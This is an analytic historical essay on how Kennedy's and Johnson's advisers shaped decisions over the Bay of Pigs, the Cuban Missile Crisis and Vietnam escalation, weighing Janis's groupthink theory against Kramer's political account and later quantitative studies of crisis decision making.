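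Kennedy asked Schlesinger's opinion after the meeting, and Schlesinger felt that he had answered badly. He set out his case against the operation properly in a memorandum of 5 April, predicting a long civil conflict, calling the evidence for an uprising inconclusive, and warning that the United States might end up sending in the Marines. But he also gave the arguments for going ahead, and concluded that the risks of the operation only "slightly outweigh" those of abandoning it, which Kennedy could easily have read as a close call.

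Within a week of opposing the invasion in writing, Schlesinger was helping to prepare its cover story. On 10 April he sent another long memorandum, on how to handle the political consequences. He advised that junior officials should tell any necessary lies, to protect Kennedy's reputation. The next day Barnes (1961), in *Memorandum From C. Tracy Barnes*, followed up a conversation with Schlesinger about how to answer reporters who asked whether the CIA was involved.

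Chester Bowles, Rusk's deputy, wrote that the government should not go ahead "simply because we are wound up and cannot stop". Rusk did not pass this objection on to the group.

The critics mostly wrote about world opinion, international law and who would govern Cuba afterwards. The planners could concede many of these points and still maintain that the landing would work. Schlesinger also doubted it would, but he had no figures of his own to counter theirs.

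### Janis's theory of groupthink

Irving Janis developed his theory of groupthink after wondering how such able people had accepted such a poor plan. In *Groupthink*, he traced the decision to the group's drive for agreement and found the same fault in the decisions over Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and the escalation in Vietnam.

Janis thought that groupthink was most likely when members worked closely together, shared values and faced a crisis that put them all under stress. The 1982 edition of his book added organisational faults: isolation from outside experts, a leader who promotes a favourite option, no methodical procedures, and members with similar backgrounds. It also added circumstances that make people doubt themselves, such as a recent failure, a moral dilemma, or a threat to which nobody sees a better answer than the leader's.

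Janis expected members of a close group to feel accepted and therefore freer to speak. But he thought they also come to believe in whatever the leader or the majority proposes, mainly because disagreement would disturb a group that supports their confidence and self-esteem, rather than because they fear punishment. They may suppress a doubt without noticing.

He described eight symptoms, most of which he illustrated from the Bay of Pigs.

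| Symptom | Janis's evidence from the Bay of Pigs |
|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | Officials thought they could hide the American role even after news of the plan leaked |
| Shared excuses for ignoring warnings | None; his examples come from Vietnam and Pearl Harbor |
| Belief in the group's own morality | Kennedy moved to other business after Fulbright spoke, without asking for reactions |
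| Stereotypes of the enemy | The group thought Castro's forces weak and Castro incapable of suppressing an uprising |
| Pressure on doubters | Kennedy let the CIA rebut each doubt at once, and did not call on Schlesinger when he polled the group |
| Self-censorship | Schlesinger asked only "a few timid questions" in the meetings |
| Illusion of unanimity | Kennedy, Rusk and McNamara had different assumptions about the plan but did not discuss them |
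| "Mindguards", who shield the leader from unwelcome information | Robert Kennedy told Schlesinger not to press his objections; Rusk held back those of Bowles and two other officials |

Janis thought a group with most of these symptoms would decide badly in six ways. It discusses only a few options, often two. It does not reconsider its first choice when new risks appear, or look for ways to improve the options it has rejected. It seldom consults the experts in its own organisations, and it favours facts that support its choice. It makes no plans for setbacks.

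The documents support some of Janis's account. Kirkpatrick found no real plan for what would follow the landing, whether it succeeded or failed. But Kennedy ordered several reassessments, and the Joint Chiefs warned in writing about possible Cuban jets. This counts against Janis's statement that none of Kennedy's advisers questioned the CIA's assumptions about Castro's forces. Janis wrote roughly 25 years before the State Department published its volume of documents, and he relied on Schlesinger's memoir for much of his evidence about the mood in the meetings. Schlesinger could reliably explain why he kept quiet himself, but he could not know as much about why others did.

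### Kramer's objection and the replies

In 1998 Roderick Kramer, who studies organisations at Stanford, re-examined the case using declassified documents, oral histories and newer memoirs. He concluded that Janis had overstated the effect of the group's wish to stay close. In his view, Kennedy judged the options mainly by their political consequences, especially the losses and damage to his reputation he wanted to avoid. Kramer argued the same about Lyndon Johnson and Vietnam.

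The changes to the plan support Kramer. Kennedy repeatedly raised the question of whether people would see that the United States was behind the landing, and he gave up military advantages to hide its role. Cancelling would also have hurt him politically. The State Department's historians write that he feared the embarrassment of disbanding the exiles and the accusation that he had thrown away the last good chance to remove Castro. His advisers also had little time to become a close group. Most had worked with him in government for only weeks, and Dulles and Bissell had run the project under Eisenhower.

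But a failed invasion would be the worst political result, so a president worried about his reputation had good reason to find out whether this one would fail. Political stakes explain Kennedy's preference for a quieter landing much better than they explain his belief that it could succeed.

*Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) still emphasizes the group but proposes a different mechanism, a "runaway norm" in which members compete to be more extreme than one another against an enemy. Bowles's notes on a meeting five days after the landing fit this description. He wrote that Robert Kennedy was "slamming into anyone who suggested that we go slowly". But the meeting followed a humiliating defeat, so the notes are weak evidence about the mood before the decision.

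A better defence of Janis would combine his account with Kramer's. In Yale Alumni Magazine's *A brief history of groupthink*, the psychologist Philip Zimbardo argues that leaders can influence a group just by making their views known. If Kennedy's advisers knew that he cared most about concealment, they could have concentrated on that and left the military assumptions unquestioned. According to Janis, Robert Kennedy told Schlesinger that the president had made up his mind and needed everyone's help. Here the president's preferences and the pressure to agree worked together. One case cannot show how often this happens, and researchers have since tested groupthink across many decisions.

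### Explaining the capture

Kennedy repeatedly overruled the CIA on how visible the operation should be, but he accepted the planners' assumptions about whether the landing would work, because most of the assessments that reached him came from them or depended on their information. This could happen without anyone deceiving him. Kirkpatrick thought that haste and overwork had made the planners lose sight of how poor the odds had become.

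If pressure to agree was the main reason the plan went ahead, advisers would have had doubts that they did not raise in the meetings. Schlesinger had such doubts, and Taylor's inquiry found that the Joint Chiefs had seemed to approve the final plan despite reservations. Letters or diaries showing that McNamara or the chiefs privately expected defeat would make this explanation much stronger. But the plan went ahead even though Rusk and Fulbright objected aloud.

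To counter group pressure, Janis recommended that the leader hold back any preference at the start, ask every member to criticise, and have someone act as devil's advocate at each meeting. He also recommended a "second-chance" meeting before the final choice, to air remaining doubts. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a management scholar writing in Yale Alumni Magazine, warns that colleagues discount a permanent critic, and prefers to share the role among members. These measures help only if someone in the group already knows about the problem.

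The planners' control of information is the best-supported explanation of why the plan's prospects looked better to Kennedy than they were. If it was the main cause, even people who were free to criticise the plan should have gone wrong where they relied on the CIA. The Joint Chiefs' February evaluation comes close to a test of this. The Chiefs criticised the plan's logistics at length, but they had to take the agency's estimate of Cuba's air defences on trust. Analysts outside the project thought an uprising less likely than the planners did.

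Kennedy seems to have blamed the agency too. The CIA's own history of the inquiry says that he accepted the resignations of Dulles and Bissell without waiting for the investigations to finish. Documents released by the National Security Archive (2026) show that he considered dismantling the agency and had Schlesinger study how the British organised their intelligence services. Kennedy's reaction is only modest evidence about the cause of the failure, since a president in trouble has his own reasons to blame an agency.

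When planners control the information, critics need their own access to the facts. Analysts with no part in the operation should interpret the intelligence, and the planners should put each version of the plan in writing and leave copies with the people who must judge it. A devil's advocate in the Cabinet Room who had only the CIA's papers would have started from the same figure of 7,000 insurgents as everyone else.

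If political stakes were the main cause, Kennedy would have gone ahead even with accurate information about the odds. His exchange with Bissell on 29 March comes closest to testing this. Kennedy may have understood that the guerrilla option was gone and continued anyway, accepting a greater military risk to keep the operation deniable, as Kramer's account would predict. Or Bissell's answer may have been lost among the oral briefings, in which case the problem was that Kennedy was poorly informed. Taylor's inquiry suggests the second explanation, but its members included Robert Kennedy, who had reason to prefer it.

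Better intelligence alone would not stop a president who feared the consequences of cancelling more than the risk of defeat. Someone outside the project would need to assess those consequences early and compare them with the consequences of failure. The CIA's paper of 12 April included a plan to cancel by sending the ships to Puerto Rico's Vieques Island or to American ports and telling the exiles that Castro had learned the details of the landing. But by then it was too late to stop the troops from embarking. Kennedy could have set an earlier deadline and required his own written order before the ships sailed, so that the invasion would not go ahead just because he had failed to stop it.

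## The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962

On 16 October 1962, eighteen months after the Bay of Pigs, Kennedy learned that American spy planes had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. He called together the advisers who became the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm, and for thirteen days they argued over how to get the missiles out without starting a nuclear war. On 28 October Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, announced that he would withdraw them. Irving Janis, who had used the Bay of Pigs to explain groupthink, chose the missile crisis as one of his two examples of a group that had avoided it. He relied largely on what the participants had written. But Kennedy had secretly recorded many of the meetings, and the sides are less clearly divided on the tapes than in those accounts.

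### The procedures Janis credited

Janis thought Kennedy had drawn the right lessons from the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. Before the invasion, officials had mostly kept to their own subjects. In ExComm, Kennedy wanted everyone to question everything, so the secretary of the treasury could challenge a general's estimate. He expected his brother Robert, the attorney general, and Theodore Sorensen, his counsel and speechwriter, to press each argument until its weaknesses showed. This differed from devil's advocacy because neither man had to oppose a particular plan.

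The group also divided in two. One half wrote the case for blockading Cuba and the other the case for an air strike. They then exchanged papers, criticised each other's and revised their own. Kennedy brought in outsiders, among them Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, and Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow who knew Khrushchev. He stayed away from some meetings, partly so the press would see him keeping to his normal schedule. Janis believed advisers spoke more freely when they could not tell which way the president was leaning.

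Much of this picture comes from *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy's memoir, which Sorensen edited for publication after Robert's assassination in 1968. "We all spoke as equals," Robert wrote. He said that the group had no chairman and that Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, often could not attend. Sheldon Stern, then a historian at the Kennedy Library, was the first person outside ExComm to hear the tapes. In History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*, he counts Rusk at 19 of the 20 recorded meetings. The recorders were in the White House, so they did not capture ExComm's sessions without the president on 17 and 19 October, which took place at the State Department. Historians still depend on minutes for those sessions, which Janis particularly valued.

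### From air strike to blockade, 16 to 22 October

ExComm could recommend bombing the missile sites, invading the island, blockading it, or negotiating, perhaps by offering to remove American missiles from Turkey and Italy. At first, President Kennedy and most of his advisers wanted an air strike. "We're going to take out those missiles," he told them. That afternoon he told Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, the same. Kornbluh (2022), in *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson*, recounts that Stevenson urged Kennedy to explore a peaceful solution first. The next morning Stevenson sent a memorandum saying Kennedy should have made clear that missile bases anywhere were negotiable.

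Several people in ExComm proposed alternatives to bombing. The historian Mark White, who traced the debate through transcripts and minutes, credits Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, with introducing the blockade on 16 October. George Ball, who later dissented over Vietnam, compared a surprise attack on Cuba to Pearl Harbor. On 17 October Thompson argued for a blockade against Acheson, who wanted military action. The next day Thompson persuaded the president to consider it more seriously, predicting that it would lead to negotiations. Kennedy had chosen the blockade by 20 October and announced it on television on 22 October.

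Robert Kennedy, one of the two official challengers, contributed less to this change than his memoir suggests. On the first day he argued for invasion, because Khrushchev could replace any missiles that bombing destroyed. He also wondered aloud whether the United States could "sink the Maine again", meaning stage an incident like the explosion that preceded the war with Spain in 1898. By 18 October he supported the blockade, and he acknowledged Ball's influence. President Kennedy could tell his brother to test every argument, but the objections that changed the discussion came from people who believed them. In this respect the week resembled multiple advocacy more than devil's advocacy.

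The debate was also narrower than the list of options suggests. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reports the psychologist Clark McCauley's view that the group made two decisions. It quickly agreed that it needed a tough military response, which McCauley counts as groupthink, and only then considered carefully what form the response should take. Stevenson was the clearest opponent of that early agreement. On 20 October he proposed demilitarising Cuba under United Nations observers, giving up the American naval base at Guantánamo, and holding a summit, with talks on the missiles in Turkey and Italy to follow. Kennedy set most of this aside but did not rule out discussing a missile trade.

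### The missile trade, 27 October

On the evening of 26 October Khrushchev offered privately to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised never to invade Cuba. The next morning Radio Moscow broadcast a further demand, that the Americans remove their Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey. In History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Myth You Probably Believe*, Stern goes through the day's recordings, which show Kennedy arguing for this trade against nearly everyone else in the room.

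Kennedy pointed out that the Jupiters had little military use and that Khrushchev had made the offer in public, where most people would think it fair. If the United States refused, he argued, it would soon be flying 500 bombing sorties and possibly invading. The Soviets might then seize Berlin, and the allies who had admired American firmness would wish he had accepted. His advisers had serious objections. Turkey belonged to NATO, and its government had told American officials that it would not accept losing the missiles. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned that everyone in the government who dealt with the alliance expected real trouble from a trade. Thompson feared that Soviet planes and technicians would stay in Cuba. Robert Kennedy thought that even discussing Turkey would give up the better offer from the night before.

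Officials had also done little to prepare the option the president wanted. Kennedy complained that he had been talking about the Turkish missiles for a week, and Rusk admitted that they had "not actually talked with the Turks". Rusk then drafted a reply to Khrushchev that postponed every question outside Cuba. Kennedy asked whether the reply in effect rejected Khrushchev's offer. Bundy and Rusk said it did not, but Douglas Dillon, the secretary of the treasury, conceded that it rejected the immediate link with Turkey. An undeveloped option and a slanted draft can be enough for advisers to control a leader's decision, but they failed here because Kennedy listened closely to the draft and already knew what he wanted.

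Kennedy agreed to try answering the first letter, but predicted that Khrushchev would raise the missiles in Turkey again. He then invited eight of the advisers into the Oval Office. Rusk suggested that Robert Kennedy tell the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States could not make a public bargain, but that the president would remove the Jupiters once the crisis was over. The group quickly agreed. Robert Kennedy met Dobrynin that evening, with instructions to say that any Soviet mention of the promise would cancel it. The president and Rusk also arranged a fallback in which the secretary-general of the United Nations would propose the same trade as if it were his own. Khrushchev's announcement the next morning made the fallback unnecessary. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Jupiters had left Turkey by the end of April 1963.

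According to Portside's *The Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2023), a reprint of research by the National Security Archive, only Kennedy and the eight officials he had invited knew of the promise at the time. Vice President Lyndon Johnson, Dillon, and CIA director John McCone were not among them. The same account lists McNamara as a supporter of removing the Jupiters, whereas Stern says he strenuously opposed the trade. The accounts may conflict less than they appear to, since McNamara could have thought the missiles obsolete and still objected to trading them away.

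The advisers' opposition did not stop the trade, but it seems to have changed its form. Their main objection was that an open bargain would damage NATO, and Rusk's formula met it by keeping the bargain secret. Kennedy had also listened to the opponents' arguments for most of a day before he left some of them out. But the people he left out could not comment on the actual terms or learn from what had happened.

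The public did not know about the trade either. Within hours of the settlement, Kennedy told former President Eisenhower that the Soviets had attached no condition except the promise not to invade. Robert's memoir said that he had suggested ignoring the second message and answering the first. Stern thinks the participants invented this story to hide the trade. In 1989 Dobrynin disclosed his cable reporting the meeting, and Sorensen admitted that he had removed the deal from the memoir. Janis had published both editions of his book by then, so he had presented the crisis as a model without fully knowing how Kennedy had settled it.

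### Robert Kennedy's role

Historians still disagree about how much credit Robert Kennedy deserves. Arthur Schlesinger, in a biography published in 1978, called him "a dove from the start" and quoted his warning on the first day that bombing would kill a great many people. History News Network's *Was Robert Kennedy Really the Dove*, also by Stern, explains that Robert was complaining that bombing would bring so much criticism without solving the problem, and that he wanted an invasion instead. Schlesinger found the remark in Robert's papers and could not have heard the tape. On 25 October Robert proposed bombing the missile sites after giving Soviet personnel ten minutes to leave. Among his last recorded words, on 27 October, were "I'd like to take Cuba back."

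White accepts that the memoir exaggerates but is more generous to Robert. In White's account, Robert helped settle the consensus for a blockade on 19 October and did valuable work with Dobrynin. Two other writers whom Stern criticises are kinder still. Robert Caro credits him with changing the tone of the discussion in the first week, and Michael Dobbs describes him as "a chastened man" by 27 October.

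White and Stern quote Robert Kennedy's remarks of 19 October to support opposite views of him. White quotes him saying that a sneak attack was not in American traditions and that the Soviets needed room to pull back. Stern quotes him saying that it would be better for the country's grandchildren to eliminate the Soviet threat now. He could easily have meant both, since the next day he proposed a blockade followed by an air strike if work on the sites continued, which would remove the missiles by force but without surprise. White observes that President Kennedy might well have gone to war if he had followed that advice in the second week.

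A leader who appoints a challenger cannot assume that the challenges will favour caution. On 27 October, Robert Kennedy persistently challenged the president to his face, but he was arguing against the trade that his brother thought necessary to avoid a war. Robert then went to Dobrynin and offered the trade himself.

### The premise about Berlin, and Stevenson's punishment

Lubna Qureshi, an independent historian, disputes Janis's favourable verdict altogether. In *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a talk to American historians in January 2026, Qureshi (2026) argues that ExComm's members wrongly assumed throughout that Khrushchev had put missiles in Cuba as part of a wider plan against West Berlin. In Qureshi's view, he was responding to the missiles in Turkey and to American covert operations against Cuba. Qureshi adds that the White House punished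 Stevenson for disagreeing.

Stern also considers the Jupiters a key reason for Khrushchev's decision, which gives the criticism of the premise some support. Kennedy was still worried about Berlin on 27 October, but by then the worry was one of his reasons for accepting the trade, because he thought the West might lose Berlin if the United States attacked Cuba. If the premise was wrong, ExComm's questioning across specialties did not expose the error, which made the crisis look more dangerous in the first week and a compromise more attractive in the second.

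The evidence that the White House punished Stevenson is strong. In December 1962 the *Saturday Evening Post* published an article by Stewart Alsop and Charles Bartlett, both friends of the president, in which an unnamed official said that "Adlai wanted a Munich", comparing Stevenson to the British leaders who gave in to Hitler in 1938. The article attacked him for wanting to trade bases, which Kennedy had just done. Alsop later wrote that Kennedy had edited the draft, cutting a paragraph favourable to Stevenson but keeping the Munich quotation. Letters between Alsop and his editor, described in Portside (2022), indicate that Kennedy was the unnamed official. Schlesinger asked the president to deny the story publicly. Kennedy instead wrote Stevenson a sympathetic letter, claiming that he had not talked to any newspapermen about the crisis.

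Qureshi's version needs some adjustment. The talk's summary says Stevenson favoured a solution short of a blockade, but Kornbluh says he strongly endorsed the blockade as a way to gain time for negotiations. The attack on Stevenson also came weeks after the decision, so it cannot have silenced anyone in October. It would instead have discouraged the next adviser who thought of proposing a concession. Stevenson suffered in public for advice the president had followed, because admitting that Stevenson had been right would have exposed the trade.

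### Comparing 1962 with 1961

The Bay of Pigs is an attractive comparison because the president and most of his senior advisers, including Rusk, McNamara and Bundy, were the same. But much besides the procedures had changed between the invasion and the missile crisis.

| | Bay of Pigs, 1961 | Missile crisis, 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the decision | A CIA project already under way when Kennedy took office | A Soviet move that took Washington by surprise |
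| Main evidence | Estimates from the officers planning the landing | Photographs that the whole group could examine |
| Time | About three months of scattered meetings | Six days of intense discussion before the announcement |
| Cost of failure | A lost brigade and a humiliated president | Possibly a nuclear war |
| Kennedy's time in office | Under three months | Twenty-one months |

Any of these differences might have improved the discussion even without new procedures. President Kennedy told the Joint Chiefs on 19 October that an attack on Cuba could end in 80 to 100 million casualties, a belief that would have given him good reason to listen to objections. Robert Kennedy was the adviser whose position most resembled that of the CIA's planners in 1961. He had helped to run Operation Mongoose, the secret programme to overthrow Castro, and he began by asking for an invasion. White thinks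 his work on Mongoose may partly explain why.

Kennedy's political instincts had not changed much since 1961, and he still worried about how his actions would look to the public and the allies. In 1961 he weakened the landing to hide the American role, and in 1962 he hid a concession so that he could make it without a political backlash. This fits Roderick Kramer's political explanation of the Bay of Pigs, and it suggests that the same concern for appearances can do harm in one crisis and good in another.

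Kennedy was also lucky. American analysts spotted launchers for short-range nuclear missiles in Cuba on 25 October, but according to the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*, American policymakers learned only in 1992 that the warheads were there too. Invading troops could have faced nuclear weapons. McNamara heard the news at a conference in Havana and had to hold on to a table to steady himself. On 27 October, a Soviet battery shot down an American spy plane over Cuba. If Moscow had replied differently the next morning, the same discussions could have looked like the prelude to a catastrophe.

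Open argument probably helped move Kennedy away from an immediate air strike, because he can be heard wanting one on 16 October and the people who offered alternatives are on record. It is much harder to tell whether the new procedures produced that argument, because the two cases differ in so many ways.

### Studies of more than two cases

Several researchers have therefore scored larger sets of decisions in a uniform way. In *Decision Making during International Crises*, Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) checked 19 crises that American presidents faced between 1947 and 1973 for seven decision-making faults, such as considering too few options, searching poorly for information and overlooking the risks of the preferred choice. Outside experts rated each crisis's outcome for American interests and for the level of international conflict. Crises with more faults tended to end worse on both measures.

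Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, re-examined the missile crisis, the best documented of the study's 19 crises, and objected that newer evidence showed the study's sources to be incomplete. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) returned to the case themselves in the same issue, in *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. If the best records were misleading, those of the other crises may have been worse. Hindsight is another problem. Books about a disaster focus on mistakes, so a researcher who works from books may find more faults where things went badly, regardless of what the meetings were like.

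A later study, Schafer and Crichlow's *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (2002), avoids the first difficulty by using different cases. The researchers coded 31 decisions made from 1975 to 1993, asked 21 foreign policy experts to rate the outcomes, and used regression analysis to see which features of a case went with good results. The situation a government faced made very little difference, but how it had organised the group and how well the group handled information were both significantly related to the outcome. The study replicates the earlier finding without relying on the missile crisis. However, the researchers still coded each process from accounts written after the outcome was known.

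Keller, Yang and James (2022) widened the sample again in *Decision-Making in U.S. Foreign Policy Crises*, coding every American case in a large international data set on crises. After allowing for structural factors such as the balance of power between the two sides, they found that leaders' traits, the political context and the structure of the advisory system all affected how severe the violence was and how central it was to the American response. This supports the idea that a president's advisory arrangements matter, but the study did not test groupthink, and a less violent response is not always a better one.

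Philip Tetlock and colleagues tested the theory of groupthink in 1992, in a study that Esser calls the most rigorous on historical cases. They analysed ten decisions, Janis's original seven and three others he had suggested. They used a Q-sort, in which raters arrange a fixed set of statements about how a group works by how well each fits a particular book's account. They then compared the results with ideal patterns for groupthink, for careful groups and for groups that were defective in other ways. The missile crisis matched the careful pattern and the Bay of Pigs matched groupthink, as Janis had said. The 1980 hostage rescue did not fit the groupthink pattern.

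The raters worked from historians' accounts, so the result for the missile crisis partly reflects the participants' memoirs. Most of the ExComm tapes were still closed in 1992. The study's findings about causes are more informative because they draw on all ten cases. Faults in a group's structure and procedures were strongly linked to a drive for agreement. Cohesion, which Janis considered the most important cause, and stressful circumstances were only weakly linked to it. *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), an earlier article by Schafer and Crichlow, re-examined the 19 crises and also found that errors in handling information were more common where there was no tradition of impartial leadership or methodical procedure.

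McCauley's analysis shows why counting warning signs is not enough. He looked for eight possible causes of groupthink in each of Janis's cases. The failure to prepare for Pearl Harbor had three of them and counted as groupthink, whereas the careful choice of a blockade in 1962 had five and did not. The best predictors of groupthink were insulation from outsiders, a leader who promotes a favourite option and members with similar backgrounds.

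Reviews of the wider literature have found limited support for groupthink theory. In *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, Turner and Pratkanis (1998) counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies, although groupthink is one of the best-known ideas in social science. They found that studies rarely reproduced the full set of symptoms and that few experiments had shown groups deciding worse under groupthink conditions. Esser reviewed 11 laboratory studies and found little support for cohesion as a cause of groupthink. In one, members of groups without close ties censored themselves more than members of cohesive groups did, the opposite of what Janis predicted.

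In most of the experiments that varied leadership, groups with a directive leader mentioned fewer facts or proposed fewer solutions, and when the leader stated a preference early, the group tended to go along with it. By that standard, Kennedy began the missile crisis badly, since he announced at the first day's meetings that he meant to destroy the missiles. But McNamara, Ball and Thompson kept arguing after they heard what he wanted, and he continued to listen. Within four days he had settled on a blockade instead.

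## Vietnam, 1954 and 1964 to 1965

In 1954 President Eisenhower decided not to send American bombers to rescue a French garrison in Vietnam, but in 1965 President Johnson decided to send large numbers of American troops there. Both presidents believed that a communist victory in Vietnam would endanger its neighbours, and both had advisers who argued hard against fighting. The chief opponent in 1965 was George Ball, the Undersecretary of State. He could write to Johnson whenever he liked and knew that Johnson read what he wrote, so lack of access cannot explain why he lost.

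### Dien Bien Phu, 1954

France had been fighting since 1946 to keep Indochina, its colony in South-East Asia, from the Viet Minh, a communist-led independence movement. In March 1954 the Viet Minh besieged a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, in north-western Vietnam. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposed American air strikes to relieve it. General Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, strongly opposed the proposal because he expected that bombing would not be enough and that ground troops would have to follow. Historians disagree about whether John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, really favoured the strikes. George's *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* cites one who thinks he did not and several who think he did.

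On 6 April 1954 Eisenhower told the National Security Council that Indochina was the first in a row of dominoes. But he would not intervene without the support of Congress and allies, and the British refused to join. The French garrison at Dien Bien Phu fell on 7 May.

Ridgway had sent army specialists to Indochina to study what a ground war would require, and he later claimed that their study had helped keep the United States out. George could not confirm this. Ridgway seems to have formally submitted the report in late April, after Eisenhower had made his decision. But officials already knew that Ridgway opposed intervention and was preparing a study to support his view, and that knowledge may have had some effect. George thought the debate was unusually vigorous and effective, but concluded that none of the participants had adequate analysis to support what they said. Apart from Ridgway's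 late report, information across the government was remarkably poor.

A poorly informed debate could still work in 1954 partly because the burden of proof lay with Radford. He wanted a new war, and Eisenhower set conditions for it that nobody could meet, so Ridgway only had to raise doubts. Eisenhower had also commanded the Allied invasion of France in 1944 and could judge for himself what bombing was likely to achieve.

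### Ball's memoranda

By the autumn of 1964 the French had left, Vietnam was divided, and the United States was supporting South Vietnam against the Viet Cong, guerrillas backed by the communist North. Officials in Washington were considering whether to bomb the North. Ball wanted the United States to withdraw. In the oral history *George Ball -- Interview I*, Ball (1971) recalled dictating a memorandum of about 75 pages at home, often starting at three or four in the morning, because he could not work on it at the office or use his staff. In it he challenged every assumption behind the policy and then set out a way to disengage.

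William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state, gave a different account of the paper's origin. According to a State Department editorial note, he wrote that Johnson had asked Ball for it at a meeting on 3 October, two days before its date. The editors found no record of such a meeting, and Ball said he had begun writing in September. The views in the paper were Ball's own, even if Johnson did ask for it.

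Ball sent copies of his memorandum to Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara, Secretary of State Dean Rusk and National Security Adviser McGeorge Bundy, William's brother, because he believed he should never approach the president behind his colleagues' backs. McNamara treated the memorandum "like a poisonous snake", horrified that anyone would put such doubts on paper. The group discussed it on two Saturday afternoons. William Bundy then circulated a 42-page paper of his own, containing all the "apparent heresies" he could think of, though it did not try to answer everything in Ball's. Three of its five options involved negotiation, but all three also continued the existing programmes. A working group began formal discussion of the two papers only on 7 November.

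That summer, Johnson had asked for as wide a range of options as possible to consider after the November election. Thomson, the former White House specialist on East Asia, called what followed Johnson's "slow-motion Bay of Pigs". In his account, the advisers agreed on bombing the North and presented it alongside two phony alternatives, which amounted to blowing up the world or running away. George had warned about such straw-man options, and Thomson's account is the best evidence that advisers captured Johnson's decision.

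Ball's memorandum could have given Johnson a serious third choice, but Ball did not press it on him while he was busy with an election campaign. Ball recalled that he showed it to Bill Moyers, a White House aide, around the beginning of January 1965, and that Moyers took it to Johnson. The fullest case against escalation therefore took about three months to reach the president, while the colleagues who had already read it prepared his options. George's custodian, the neutral official who keeps a debate balanced, would have had good reason to send it to Johnson in October.

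Johnson told Ball he had read the memorandum twice. From then on Ball wrote to him every few weeks, usually against a particular proposal to escalate, and Johnson would call a meeting and challenge him from memory on what he had written on page nine or page fourteen. Two or three times Johnson announced that Ball was right and refused the proposal, then approved it a couple of weeks later as events developed and pressure grew. Ball thought he had slowed the escalation.

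One of these papers described how each step of escalation could require the next, until the United States was at war with China and the Soviet Union. Ball first went over it with McNamara and McGeorge Bundy and noted where they disagreed, so the president could see the argument and the objections. Johnson went through it with Ball for up to two hours and then handed it back, which he had never done before. Ball did not explain why Johnson returned it, but as a result the paper was missing from the presidential files.

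Not all of Ball's predictions came true. In 1966 he was still warning, in *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to President Johnson*, that sustained bombing would more than likely lead to war with China, but it did not. An adviser who disagreed with Ball in 1965 could reasonably have thought some of his predictions too pessimistic.

### The meeting of 21 July 1965

Sustained bombing of the North began in early 1965, and American combat troops followed. By July the Viet Cong were winning. McNamara's memorandum that month, *Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965* (McNamara, 1965), described three options: withdrawing on the best terms available, holding on with about 75,000 troops while the position probably weakened, or expanding substantially. He recommended expansion. Ball had already sent Johnson the opposite advice in *Compromise Solution for South Vietnam*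 (Ball, 1965), writing that nobody could promise victory "no matter how many hundred thousand white, foreign troops we deploy".

The State Department's *Notes of Meeting*, taken by Johnson's aide Jack Valenti, cover the 21 July discussion of McNamara's plan. Before Johnson arrived, his advisers were already talking about when to announce the decision. Ball was present when one of the Bundys suggested that Rusk follow the president's speech with a "statement of total unanimity".

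Johnson asked whether anyone opposed the plan. Ball said he foresaw "a perilous voyage" but would commit to the plan if the president went ahead. When Johnson pressed him for another course, Ball replied that he had had his day in court. Johnson then complained that Ball had pointed out the danger without proposing an alternative, although Ball had sent him one three weeks earlier. Johnson told Ball to come back after lunch and make his case.

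That afternoon Ball argued that a long war would expose American weakness. He used a chart of casualties and public opinion during the Korean War to suggest that mounting losses would create pressure to strike at the heart of North Vietnam. He proposed making demands that South Vietnam's government could not accept, so that it would ask the Americans to leave. He admitted that the North would then take control. Johnson asked whether this would break the word of three presidents. Ball thought failing to defeat guerrillas would do more damage. Nobody at the table supported him. Rusk feared the communist powers would no longer believe American commitments, and Henry Cabot Lodge, soon to return to Saigon as ambassador, compared withdrawal to appeasing Hitler at Munich.

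Bundy is recorded as replying that Ball was asking for "a radical switch without evidence that it should be done". Ball now had to justify withdrawing, whereas in 1954 Radford had been the one who had to justify intervening. Ball later said that his case became less persuasive with each escalation, because his colleagues could always answer that it was too late.

Ball also argued from a weak position in the government. Keough quotes the political scientist Larry Berman, who observed that rank can put advisers in "quite unequal advocacy positions". Ball was contradicting his own boss, Secretary of State Rusk, as well as Secretary of Defense McNamara and the national security adviser. He wrote his memoranda himself and spent no more than a tenth of his time on Vietnam, whereas McNamara had the Pentagon's staff and figures. According to William Bundy, Johnson also met McNamara and Rusk privately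 before the afternoon session. Ball had a hearing, but he lacked the balanced resources that multiple advocacy requires.

### The "devil's advocate" label

Johnson used to tell Ball, "You're my devil's advocate." Ball tolerated the description but said that his dissent was deeply felt and that he would not otherwise have sat up until three or four in the morning writing it. He thought that Johnson had used the label deliberately. After the columnist Joseph Alsop found out about the October memorandum, the White House spread the word that Ball was only arguing the other side. News that the second-ranking official in the State Department thought the war unwinnable would have been much more alarming than news that he was arguing that position as part of his job.

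The devil's advocate label also made Ball's arguments easier to set aside inside the government. If his colleagues heard a sincere warning from an informed official, they had to consider why he believed it. If he was playing a part, they could listen politely and feel that they had examined the alternative. Psychologists have since tested whether people discount assigned dissent in this way. The effect is hard to measure in Ball's case because Johnson plainly did engage with the memoranda.

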